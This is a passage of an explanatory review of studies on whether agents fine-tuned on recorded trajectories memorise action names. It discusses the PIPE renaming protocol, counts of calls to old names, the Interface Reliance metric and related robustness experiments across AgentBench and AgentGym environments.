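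By the end of training, the networks in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) still took the possible labels from the prompt but chose between them using associations from training. An agent that did this would write only action names from the current list but ignore their descriptions.

Variety in the training data affects whether a network switches from general rules to memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks memorised immediately when the training tasks had little variety, made this switch at moderate variety, and often kept the general rules when variety was high. Training on a single interface provides the least variety possible. But the networks in that study learned from scratch, whereas an agent starts from a pretrained model that has already learned ways of interpreting text,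 so the timing could be quite different.

Architecture may matter too. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used images with fixed labels, so a network could either memorise the labels or read them from examples in the prompt. Networks that passed their input through the same layers repeatedly kept more of the ability to read labels from the prompt than ordinary networks did, but memorised fewer labels.

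Fine-tuning can also make a model rely more on its context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject later did better when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading ones or none. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, similarly found that models trained with context relied more on it and less on stored knowledge.

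Uzunoglu and colleagues think the result depends on which solution is simpler. They trained small models on several artificial tasks and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. On bit and string operations, more examples made the models rely on them more and made the updates during training smaller. The researchers interpret the smaller updates as a sign of a simpler solution. On modular arithmetic, neither reliance on the examples nor update size changed much.

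For a store with two actions, lookup is very simple because the agent has only two names to remember. Reading should have a greater advantage when there are many actions and each appears only a few times in the recordings. However, Gu and colleagues suggest giving agents more practice with each tool to encourage semantic learning, but this practice would also make the names easier to memorise. Both suggestions could be right if the extra practice teaches agents more about what the tools do.

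A long prompt might also favour lookup of remembered names. The list of actions usually comes at the start, so it gets further away with every page the agent opens, while a remembered name is equally easy to use at every step. This explanation is more speculative, because a long transcript also contains earlier calls that the agent can copy.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used one fixed instruction to train models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with paraphrases of that instruction. Training reduced the variation in their scores by 54% to 71% for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with no clear change at 8 billion. This might suggest that fixed prompts are less of a problem, but every paraphrase asked for the same two words, "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". A model that ignored the instruction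 would also give stable answers, and only a change in the required words would reveal this.

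## What happens when actions are renamed

Gu and colleagues tested whether trained agents read action names or remember them. They changed the names, left the tasks the same, and applied their test protocol, PIPE, to 16 environments. They released the study in February 2026 and presented it that year at the machine-learning conference ICML.

### How PIPE renames actions

PIPE is the layer of code that renamed the shop's `search` and `click` actions. It replaces the old names in the prompt and in every observation, and translates the agent's calls back to the old names.

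The layer rejects calls that use an old name. In the renamed shop, an agent that writes `click[Buy Now]` gets the error message "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead", and nothing happens in the store. Without this rule, an agent could keep using the names from training without penalty. The message also includes the name that works, which gives the agent a chance to recover.

Every environment has two renamed versions. *Synonym renaming* replaces each action name with a word or phrase of similar meaning, and *symbol renaming* replaces it with a meaningless token. Several reviewers familiar with tool-using agents independently checked each proposed synonym. The researchers kept a synonym only if the reviewers agreed that it meant the same thing as the original name and made the action neither easier nor harder to use.

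| Environment | Original name | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | `go to` | `navigate to` | `z1` |
| ALFWorld | `take` | `grab` | `z2` |
| ALFWorld | `open` | `unseal` | `z4` |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | `look at` | `inspect` | `z2` |
| SciWorld | `connect` | `link` | `z11` |
| SciWorld | `pour` | `decant` | `z19` |
| Weather (questions about the weather) | `get_historical_temp` | `fetch_past_temperature` | `z3` |

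Some of the synonyms, such as `unseal` and `decant`, are much rarer words than the originals. The symbols start again at `z1` in each environment, so `z2` means `take` in the household game and `look at` in the science game. An agent has to work out from the prompt what each symbol does.

The replacement also changes ordinary sentences in the prompt. TextCraft is a game in which the agent makes Minecraft items from recipes, using the actions `get`, `inventory` and `craft`. In the symbol version of the prompt, the recipes are "to z3 items in Minecraft", and the agent can "z1" an object from "the z2 or the environment". A careful reader can still tell that `z1` fetches something and `z3` makes something, but the text is harder to follow. Untrained models read the same altered prompts, so their scores give some idea of how much harder.

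PIPE renames different things in different environments. In AgentGym's version of ALFWorld, it renames 13 household commands. In AgentBench's version, it keeps the commands and changes the labels before the agent's thought and action from `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` to `THINK` and `MOVE`. In the word-guessing game Wordle, it changes the label `Action:` to `Guess:`. These label changes test reliance on a format more than on the names of actions.

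### The environments and models

Six of the environments come from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. ALFWorld and WebShop are in both collections, so there are 14 different environments, including a Linux terminal, a maze, databases and a film catalogue. The researchers left out several AgentGym environments that needed online access. The number of test tasks ranges from 300 in AgentBench's database environment to 20 in Weather, where each task is worth 5 percentage points.

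On AgentBench, the trained agents are the AgentLM models that Zeng and colleagues built from Llama 2. On AgentGym, Gu and colleagues tested four open models before and after trajectory-SFT: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. The training data contained 14,350 recorded runs from the ten environments, all with the original action names. They trained all of Qwen3-8B's parameters in one pass through the data. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini without this training.

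They summarised the effect of new names by comparing the average score on the two renamed versions with the score on the original. If these scores are $s_{\text{syn}}$, $s_{\text{sym}}$ and $s_{\text{orig}}$, the *renaming change* is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{\text{syn}} + s_{\text{sym}}}{2} - s_{\text{orig}}$$

A negative value is a loss. (The paper's text and tables give this gap opposite signs.)

### Three results for one model

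Training had very different effects on Qwen3-8B in three of the AgentGym environments:

| Environment | Version of Qwen3-8B | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Renaming change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | untrained | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | +3.2 |
| WebShop | trained | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 | −3.8 |
| SciWorld | untrained | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | −7.0 |
| SciWorld | trained | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | −22.9 |
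| ALFWorld | untrained | 46 | 47 | 52 | +3.5 |
| ALFWorld | trained | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 | −14 |

Training raised the score by about 76 points in the original store. In the renamed stores, the trained model outscored the untrained one by 67 points with synonyms and 70 points with symbols. About nine tenths of the gain carried over to the new names, so most of what this model learned about shopping did not depend on the words `search` and `click`.

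In SciWorld, training raised the model's score by 26 points with the original action names, but by only 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. Renaming the actions removed more than half of this gain, though the trained model still outscored the untrained one.

ALFWorld is the worst case. Training raised the score on the ordinary test, which uses the original names, by 5 points, but with new names the trained model did 10.5 to 14.5 points worse than the untrained one. With 200 test tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 5-point gain could therefore be chance, but the fall from 51% to about 37% probably isn't.

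The other three models gave similar results in SciWorld. Renaming lowered the four models' scores by 4 to 7 points before training and by 21 to 31 points after. The models differed more in WebShop. The trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 85.8 to 50.6 with synonyms and to 75.0 with symbols, while the two larger models lost 6 to 9 points on average.

The largest drop was in AgentBench's copy of the same store. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with the synonyms `query` and `select`, and 3.1 with symbols. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 4.4 before any agent training. The choice of synonyms is unlikely to be the reason, because the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM fell from 78.9 to 5.5 with `find` and `press` in a later paper, *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026).

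It is hard to say why AgentLM collapsed in this store when the trained Qwen3-8B hardly changed. AgentLM is based on an older model, and its training data had 351 shopping runs, compared with 3,930 for Qwen3-8B. The prompts and the rest of the training data also differed. Any of these differences could matter, and the study did not test them separately.

### A more cautious claim

Renaming actions also changed the scores of some models without trajectory-SFT. In WebShop, the untrained Gemma 3 4B fell from 28.3 to 11.6 with synonyms and 16.1 with symbols, and one of the OpenAI models fell from 21.9 to about 7. In SciWorld, the same OpenAI model rose from 62.4 to 75.3 with synonyms. Renaming can therefore make a task harder or easier for a model that never trained on the old names, which complicates the comparison between trained and untrained agents.

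Gu and colleagues made their main claim more cautious between the preprint and the conference version. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that trajectory-SFT "substantially amplifies" interface shortcuts and that models without it "remain largely stable". In the revised abstract on the ICML site, they wrote that task-specific trajectory-SFT "can amplify" reliance on the forms seen in training. They now report sharp losses "in several environments" and describe other agents as "often more stable".

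The revised wording fits the results better than the preprint's, which suggests large losses wherever an agent had trained on recorded runs. Qwen3-8B had trained this way but kept nearly all of its gain in WebShop. Both versions are consistent with the sharp losses in SciWorld and the collapse of AgentLM.

### Calls to the old names

An agent might score low after renaming because it remembers the old names, but it might also have misunderstood `decant` or been confused by a prompt full of symbols. Gu and colleagues therefore counted *old-name calls*, in which an agent writes a name that the renamed interface no longer accepts. These calls are more direct evidence of a remembered name than a low score, because the old name is not in the current list of actions.

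In SciWorld, the untrained models almost never made such calls, and the trained ones made many:

| Model | Renaming change, untrained | Renaming change, trained | Old-name calls per task, untrained (synonyms / symbols) | Old-name calls per task, trained (synonyms / symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −6.6 | −30.2 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 13.2 / 14.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −5.9 | −30.8 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 8.3 / 11.4 |
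| Qwen3-8B | −7.0 | −22.9 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 3.7 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −3.8 | −21.2 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 3.9 / 5.3 |

The SciWorld runs used for training average about 20 rounds, so 13 or 14 rejected calls per task are a large waste. The two Gemma models used the old action names most often and also lost the most points.

In one WebShop run, the agent has to find a men's dress shirt that meets several conditions. The prompt lists `find[keywords]` and `press[value]` as the valid actions. The agent sensibly writes that it should select the matching filters, but then calls `click[delft]`. The environment rejects the call and gives `press` as the replacement. The agent then calls `click[xx-large]` and gets the same error.

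A household run goes wrong in the same way. The agent has to inspect a CD under a desk lamp and reasons that the CD is probably on the desk. It writes `go to desk 1`, and the error message gives `navigate to` as the correct name. The agent then writes `go to drawer 1`. In both runs, the agent's plan is reasonable, but after the error it changes the object of the command and keeps the rejected verb.

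The type of new name can also matter. In WebShop, the trained Gemma 3 4B made 4.0 old-name calls per task with synonyms but only 0.09 with symbols, and it scored 24 points higher with symbols. In ALFWorld, it made 5.5 such calls with synonyms and 2.1 with symbols. This is surprising if symbols are the harder test, as Gu and colleagues intended. `press` may be close enough in meaning to `click` to trigger the old name, while `z2` is so unusual that the model has to rely on the prompt. In SciWorld, however, all four trained models made more old-name calls with symbols, so this explanation does not hold everywhere.

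A model can make old-name calls even without trajectory-SFT. In SQLGym, where the agent answers questions by writing database queries, the "action name" is the marker that opens a block of SQL code. PIPE replaces the language label in that marker with `query` or `z`. With `query`, Gemma 3 4B made 6.9 old-name calls per task before trajectory-SFT and 0.4 after. The model probably learned to use the original marker before agent training, because SQL code in ordinary text often has it.

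Old-name calls could explain some of the loss in ALFWorld, but probably not all of it. With symbols as action names, the trained Qwen3-8B made 0.39 old-name calls per task, or about 78 over 200 tasks. Its success rate fell by 13.5 points, which is 27 more failed tasks. A single rejected call takes up only one step in a long run, and a run that gets stuck accounts for many of the 78 calls.

Gu and colleagues also give an example of a different kind of failure, in which the agent broke the rules of the exchange without going back to an old action name. In AgentBench's database environment, the agent had to find the total number of medals won by the United States. Instead of running a query, it gave the column heading "Total" as its answer, then invented further questions from the user and answered those too.

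All these counts come from interfaces that reject the old names. Gu and colleagues used a separate metric, Interface Reliance, to measure which name agents prefer when either works.

### Why some environments suffer more

Gu and colleagues attribute the differences between environments to how much an agent has to learn relative to the data available. They call an environment "loose" when the agent has few actions to learn and many recordings, or long ones, to learn them from. In a "high-pressure" environment, the agent has to learn many actions from limited data, and memorising strings becomes the easier way to fit the recordings.

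This table gives the relevant figures for seven AgentGym environments, together with the results for the trained Qwen3-8B:

| Environment | Action names | Recorded runs | Average rounds per run | Renaming change | Old-name calls per task (synonyms / symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 26 | 2,120 | 19.9 | −22.9 | 3.69 / 6.70 |
| Weather | 19 | 311 | 5.5 | +2.5 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ALFWorld | 13 | 2,420 | 13.3 | −14 | 0.83 / 0.39 |
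| TextCraft | 3 | 374 | 8.0 | −4.5 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| WebShop | 2 | 3,930 | 5.1 | −3.8 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| SQLGym | 1 | 3,000 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.31 / 9.56 |
| Wordle | 1 | 955 | 4.2 | −12 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop fit the explanation well, but Weather does not. Weather has 19 action names and only 311 recordings, or about 16 per name, compared with about 82 in SciWorld. It should therefore produce strong shortcuts, but three of the four trained models never called an action by its old name there, and the fourth did so 0.05 times per task when actions were renamed to synonyms. Weather's scores are too noisy to show much because it has only 20 test tasks. Wordle's scores are also noisy, since its 12-point loss amounts to three of its 25 tasks.

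SQLGym supports the explanation only weakly, because the trained Qwen3-8B solved just 12% of the tasks with the original name and its score had little room to fall. AgentBench's WebShop is harder to explain this way. It has only two actions, and its 351 recordings provide about as many runs per action as ALFWorld does in AgentGym, yet the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM lost almost all of its score there.

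The length of the runs may explain part of the pattern. Gu and colleagues point out that name errors can accumulate over a long run but have little chance to do so in a one-step environment. An agent that writes an old name at 5% of its steps would get through 77% of five-step runs without such an error, but only 36% of twenty-step runs. If agents never recover from these errors, two with the same tendency to use old names could score very differently on runs of different lengths. SciWorld and ALFWorld have the longest runs as well as large sets of actions, so the comparison cannot separate the two possible causes.

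Long runs in the training data give the agent more practice with each action, which should encourage semantic learning, but long runs at test time give it more chances to fail. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation across environments that differ in many other ways. A direct test would vary the number of actions or recordings within one environment and keep everything else the same.

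Gu and colleagues came closest to such a test when they varied the amount of training. They trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes on the recordings that Zeng and colleagues had used for AgentLM, and tested the model after each pass. In the database environment, the score with the original names rose at first while the scores with new names fell. With more training, the scores with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. The recovery was weaker in the Linux terminal.

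In SciWorld, the gap lasted through all eight training passes for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, so more training with the same names can help in one environment and do little in another. The choice of when to stop training also matters, because the version with the best ordinary score may perform poorly with new names.

### An earlier test in the household game

A year before PIPE, *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to ALFWorld's commands could cause large losses in performance. The paper compared four versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, including Meta's own instruction-following model, one trained on AgentGym's recordings, and one trained on Agent-FLAN, an improved version of AgentLM's training data. The AgentGym and Agent-FLAN data both include ALFWorld runs.

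The fourth, AgentRefine, learned from runs in environments that GPT-4o invented. In these runs the player made mistakes and then corrected them after feedback. The researchers trained the model to reproduce only the correct steps, so the mistakes were in its input but it did not learn to repeat them. None of the runs came from ALFWorld.

The researchers made four changes to the wording of the commands and adapted the game to accept the new forms. The table gives the percentage of 134 tasks that each model completed:

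| Change | Llama 3 Instruct | Trained on AgentGym | Trained on Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| `with` becomes `using` in the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| `go to` becomes `move to` | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| `take` an object `from` a place becomes `from` a place `take` an object | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
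| No space between an item's name and its number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Across the four changes, the model trained on AgentGym lost an average of 24 points and the one trained on Agent-FLAN lost 29. Llama 3 Instruct lost 1.5, and AgentRefine gained about 6. The published average losses for the AgentGym and Agent-FLAN models are slightly larger, at 25.6 and 30.4 points. Those averages also include the unchanged game and a fifth test, in which the researchers retrained the models without recordings from the test environments.

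Only the change from `go to` to `move to` replaces an action name, and it hurt the AgentGym model's performance the least of all the changes and the Agent-FLAN model's nearly the least. Changing `with` to `using` hurt both models far more, although the verbs stayed the same. The agents had apparently learned whole command patterns, including the small words and their order.

Fu and colleagues concluded that AgentRefine had learned to make decisions, while the other two trained models had memorised which action follows which observation. They credit much of AgentRefine's success to its practice in correcting mistakes. This seems plausible for agents that keep repeating a rejected command, but their further tests suggest that the practice was not why AgentRefine remained stable under new wording.

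In those tests, one model trained on 8,000 runs with corrections and another trained on runs without them. The first completed 48.5% of the original tasks and an average of 48.5% with the four changes. The model without corrections was about as stable, at 49.3% and 48.7%. Halving the training data to 4,000 runs did much more damage, reducing completion to 36.6% of the original tasks and an average of 29.7% with the changes. AgentRefine's stability could therefore come from the amount and variety of its training data, or from never having trained on ALFWorld's own commands.

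## Which name an agent chooses when both work

When a renamed store accepts `select` but rejects `click`, an agent's score depends on how strongly it prefers the old name and on whether it switches after the error message. Two agents that both start with `click` can get very different scores. Gu and colleagues measured the preference separately, using a version of the store in which `click` and `select` follow the same link, so an agent loses nothing by choosing either.

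### The two-name prompt

One of the prompts is for KnowledgeGraph, an AgentBench environment with seven tools in which the agent answers questions by querying a large collection of facts. One version of the prompt lists each tool by its name from training and gives a new name as an alias, such as `list_relations` for `get_relations` and `select_max` for `argmax`. The other version lists the new names first and gives the old ones as aliases. The agent does every task with both versions.

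Reversing the order is necessary because models often choose by position. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in name, all five models called the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for two tools with identical listings, where the first tool's share of calls was 72 points higher in two of the models. But when a request asked for a copy of an email to go to someone else, and only one email tool allowed this, all five models in Li and colleagues' tests chose that tool even when it was listed second.

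An agent that always copied the first name listed would seem to prefer the old names under one order and the new names under the other. Combining the two runs cancels out this effect.

### How Interface Reliance works

Suppose an environment has $K$ tasks. In task $k$, the agent calls actions by their original names $u_k$ times and by their synonyms $v_k$ times. *Interface Reliance* (IR) is

$$\text{IR} = \left(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_K\right)^{1/K} \quad \text{where} \quad r_k = \frac{u_k + \alpha}{v_k + \alpha}$$

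The smoothing constant $\alpha$, set to 1 in the main results, is a positive number that prevents division by zero when the agent never uses a synonym. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, 3 means the agent uses the original names about three times as often as the synonyms, and a value below 1 means it uses the synonyms more often.

IR is thus the geometric mean of the ratios $r_k$, which Gu and colleagues compute by averaging their logarithms. They explain this choice with GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour in BabyAI, a game in which an agent follows instructions on a grid. In many tasks, the model called a synonym once and never used an original name. In many others, it used original names 20 times and no synonyms. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratios for one task of each kind are

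$$\frac{0+1}{1+1} = 0.5 \qquad \frac{20+1}{0+1} = 21$$

The arithmetic mean is 10.75, nearly all of it from the longer task, while the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.24$. The arithmetic mean can also show reliance where there is none. If an agent used 20 original names in one task and 20 synonyms in another, the arithmetic mean would be about 10.5 and the geometric mean exactly 1.

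Run length still affects the result, however. An agent that writes only original names, $n$ times in every task, has an IR of

$$\frac{n+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that uses only the old names has an IR of 3 if it makes two calls per task and 21 if it makes twenty. A low IR can therefore reflect a strong preference when runs are short.

Gu and colleagues also describe two ways of combining results from the two listing orders. In the main text, they average the counts from both runs and then compute the ratio. In an appendix, they compute the log ratio for each run and average those. Suppose an agent makes 10 calls, all with old names, when the old names are listed first, and 2 calls, all with new names, when the new names are listed first. Averaging the counts gives 5 and 1, and adding one to each before dividing gives a ratio of 3. With the same adjustment, the separate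 runs have ratios of 11 and 1/3, and averaging their logs and converting back gives about 1.9. The published values could come from either method, so small differences between them mean little.

### Preferences before and after training

This table gives the IR of four models before and after trajectory-SFT in four AgentGym environments:

| Model | SciWorld | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
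| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.99 → 4.37 | 1.05 → 1.55 | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.84 → 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 2.65 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 1.05 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 → 3.94 | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.11 | 0.85 → 0.93 |

The change is clearest in SciWorld, where all four models preferred the synonyms before training and the original names afterwards. Gemma 3 4B had the highest IR after training, but Gemma 3 12B's IR rose the most, by a factor of 19, compared with about 9 for Gemma 3 4B and 5 for each Qwen model. A model's own IR before training is therefore a better baseline than 1. In the maze and in Wordle, the trained models had IRs between 0.97 and 1.22.

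In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence that familiarity affects such choices. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with the details of one tool for identifying languages, then offered the model that tool and four equivalents. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% of an even split. The training text did not consist of recorded runs, so exposure to a tool's details alone can change a model's preference.

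An agent may also underuse new tools that do something different from its old ones. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave three image tools to a research agent trained with five other tools. On questions about images, it averaged 24 web searches per question and 0.4 calls to the tool that locates objects in a picture. A general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 5 searches and 1.7 calls to that tool. Because the new tools did different things from the old ones, the agent may have lacked skill with images as well as the habit of using these tools.

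On AgentBench, Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of AgentLM:

| Environment | AgentLM 13B | AgentLM 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-14B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15.50 | 9.91 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| Linux terminal | 1.38 | 3.90 | 2.72 | 0.95 |
| Database | 1.23 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| KnowledgeGraph | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| WebShop | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The two highest values come from AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, where PIPE renames only the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, not the action verbs. These values therefore indicate that the AgentLM models relied heavily on the format of their training data. The evidence about household verbs comes from AgentGym's version, where the trained models' IR was between 1.13 and 4.37.

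This comparison is also weaker than the one on AgentGym, because the models without trajectory-SFT are not the Llama 2 models from which AgentLM was made. In the Linux terminal, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no trajectory-SFT, had a higher IR than the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM. One of the original names there is `bash`, which is common in text about computers, and its synonym is `exec`.

The results for other values of $\alpha$ help to show what lies behind an IR value. If an agent always writes the old name, its number of calls per task is $n = \alpha(\text{IR} - 1)$, and this should come out about the same whichever $\alpha$ is used:

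| Agent and environment | IR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | IR, $\alpha = 1$ | IR, $\alpha = 2$ | Implied calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM 13B, ALFWorld labels | 29.81 | 15.50 | 8.34 | 14.4, 14.5, 14.7 |
| AgentLM 70B, database | 3.34 | 2.20 | 1.62 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SciWorld | 11.58 | 7.69 | 5.09 | 5.3, 6.7, 8.2 |

The household and database values are both consistent with an agent that almost never used the new names. If so, IR is much lower in the database because the agent made fewer calls, not because its preference was weaker. The SciWorld values don't fit this pattern, so Gemma 3 4B probably used both kinds of name there.

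An IR near 1 can be misleading too. Before training, Gemma 3 12B had an IR of 0.99 in ALFWorld, but Gu and colleagues report an arithmetic mean of 9.25 for its ratios. An agent that made 17 calls per task would have almost exactly these two values if it used only original names in half of its runs and only synonyms in the other half. Gemma may therefore have picked whichever names came first and kept to them. The arithmetic means need some caution, because the trained Gemma 3 4B has one of 0.25 in SciWorld, far below its IR of 7.69, and the arithmetic mean of positive ratios can never be below their geometric mean. Those figures would be possible if the researchers had divided synonym calls by original calls for the arithmetic mean, which would not affect the ALFWorld calculation.

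### The puzzle of AgentBench's WebShop

IR and the renaming scores disagree most in AgentBench's WebShop. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM lost almost all of its score under both sets of new names, and the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. Yet their IR values were 1.00 and 0.93, so neither model strongly preferred `search` and `click` when the new names also worked. We would expect a strong preference if the models had failed because they kept using the old names.

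Gu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as a sign that agents in these environments choose actions largely by their meaning. This is plausible for KnowledgeGraph, where renaming lowered the two models' scores by only 5 to 9 points. It is hard to reconcile with the collapse in scores in WebShop, which has several other possible explanations, all of them inferences.

The 13-billion-parameter model may have made no calls that the researchers could count. Its IR was 1.00 with all three values of $\alpha$, as it would be if both counts were zero, because the ratio would then be $\alpha/\alpha = 1$. An agent that produced only unusable text would therefore appear to have no preference. But the IR would also be 1.00 if the model used both names equally or always followed the listing order. The larger model must have made some countable calls, because its IR varied with $\alpha$, from 0.92 to 0.95.

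Copying the first name listed would explain the IR but not the collapse, because an agent that copies `query` when it comes first should also be able to copy it when it is the only name available.

The old names might also help the agents even when they do not use them. A prompt that contains `search` and `click` resembles the training prompt, which may be enough to start the shopping routine the agents learned. They might then write either name. Without the old names in the prompt, they might fail to produce a proper call. This would still be reliance on the interface, but IR would not detect it because both of its prompts contain the old names.

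The number of calls and the shopping scores under the two-name prompt would help decide between these explanations. If the agents shopped well with both names listed, having the old names in the prompt probably mattered. If they made hardly any valid calls, the IR of 1 is not evidence of their preference. A comparison with AgentGym's WebShop would also help, since the trained Gemma 3 4B often called old names there, but the published IR results do not include that environment.

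Smaller disagreements occur elsewhere. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, the trained Qwen3-14B had an IR of only 1.13 but lost 15 points when the verbs changed. It made only about 0.3 old-name calls per task, so most of the loss probably had another cause, such as trouble following the altered prompt.

### Eight passes through the training data

Gu and colleagues also measured IR in their experiments with longer training, using a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) saved after each of the eight passes. For the database and the Linux terminal, eight passes through AgentLM's 1,866 recordings total about 14,900, close to the 14,350 in the single pass of their AgentGym experiments.

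In the database, IR rose early in training as the scores with new names fell, then dropped slightly once those scores began to recover. One would expect this pattern if the model first learned the old strings and then became somewhat better at reading the current ones.

The weaker recovery in the Linux terminal occurred mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is harder to overcome when names have no meaning. Their result seems to suggest the opposite, because the scores that recovered were those with meaningless names.

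In SciWorld, where the gap between the scores never closed, IR stayed high and fluctuated only slightly. It was higher for Gemma 3 4B than for Qwen3-8B at every value of $\alpha$.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found a similar partial recovery in a different test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to look up places, distances and prices with 12 tools. They then kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use. After 200 training steps, accuracy was 67.7 points lower on this test than on the ordinary one. The gap narrowed to 53.9 points after 400 steps and 50.4 after 800. The untrained model's gap was 29.8 points, though it probably had less accuracy to lose.

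Developers can safely choose the checkpoint with the best ordinary score if the agent will always use the interface it trained on. If the action names might change, they should also compare checkpoints on versions of the tasks with renamed actions. IR can help explain why a checkpoint does badly, but the WebShop results show that it can't replace this comparison. The final test should use names that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, because one selected for doing well with `find` and `press` might do worse with other words.

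## Whether a drop after renaming shows a shortcut

In AgentBench's store, two new action names cost AgentLM almost its whole score, yet the same agents had no clear preference for the old names when both sets worked. A drop after renaming can have several causes. To treat it as a sign of an interface shortcut, one has to accept four premises:

1. Renaming leaves the task as hard as it was.
2. The agent fails because it keeps using the old names.
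3. Fine-tuning on recorded runs caused this reliance on names.
4. An agent that relies on names has not learned what the actions do.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. For example, a model might keep writing an old name that it was more likely to write than the new one before any fine-tuning.

### Whether the task stays equally hard

The best evidence that a drop after renaming shows a shortcut comes from models without trajectory-SFT. Averaged over the ten AgentGym environments that Gu and colleagues used, the four open models lost about 2 points with new names before this training and about 8 points after it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 2 points with new names, GPT-4o mini stayed level and GPT-5 mini lost about 2. In ALFWorld, Gemma 3 12B without trajectory-SFT rose from 22.5 to 27 with symbols, which would be unlikely if the prompt had left their meaning unclear.

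These averages combine large changes in both directions. In AgentBench's store, GPT-5 mini scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with `query` and `select`, and 1.25 with `z1` and `z2`. The same scores from an agent with trajectory-SFT would have looked like a clear case of a shortcut. Shopping was still possible with the symbols, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 46 to 50.5 with them. GPT-5 mini may have had trouble with the call format, since it also scored 0 in Mind2Web, AgentBench's web-browsing environment, under all three sets of names. In AgentGym's store, GPT-5 mini lost about 15 points after renaming without ever calling an action by its old name.

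Renaming can also make a task easier. In the grid game BabyAI, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 46.8 with the original names, 58.2 with synonyms and 71.1 with symbols. Some synonyms are arguably clearer than the originals, such as `open and enter` for `toggle and go through`, but clearer wording cannot explain why symbols helped even more.

Other synonyms are poor matches, although reviewers approved them all. `unseal` is an odd word for opening a drawer, and in SciWorld `rinse` replaces `flush`, although rinsing a toilet is different from flushing it. In the symbol version of SciWorld, an agent must keep track of 26 tokens that differ only in their number. PIPE also puts the new names into ordinary sentences, and SciWorld's commands include common words such as `use`, `open`, `read` and `task`. Untrained models lost only 4 to 7 points there, a rough measure of the added difficulty.

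The choice of meaningless labels can matter too. *Lomekwi* (2026) describes an environment in which agents discover how to use unfamiliar tools. In 40 runs with pronounceable nonsense words such as `skond` and `varmkey`, Claude Opus often treated the labels as parts of a fantasy game. It invented objects, rules and sometimes victory messages. It still solved 24 of the 40 runs, partly by brute force.

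Even renaming tools to plain identifiers affects some models more than others. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced 15 tool names with `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions. The instruction-following version of Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80% accuracy, while Qwen3 4B stayed at 100%. Gemma 3 4B also had the largest average loss after trajectory-SFT in AgentGym, so part of that loss may come from a weakness it had before that training.

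Some of the variation is probably chance. Weather and the film catalogue, Movie, have only 20 tasks each. Suppose an agent passes about half of $N$ tasks and its runs are independent. Because the renaming change averages two renamed scores, its standard error is

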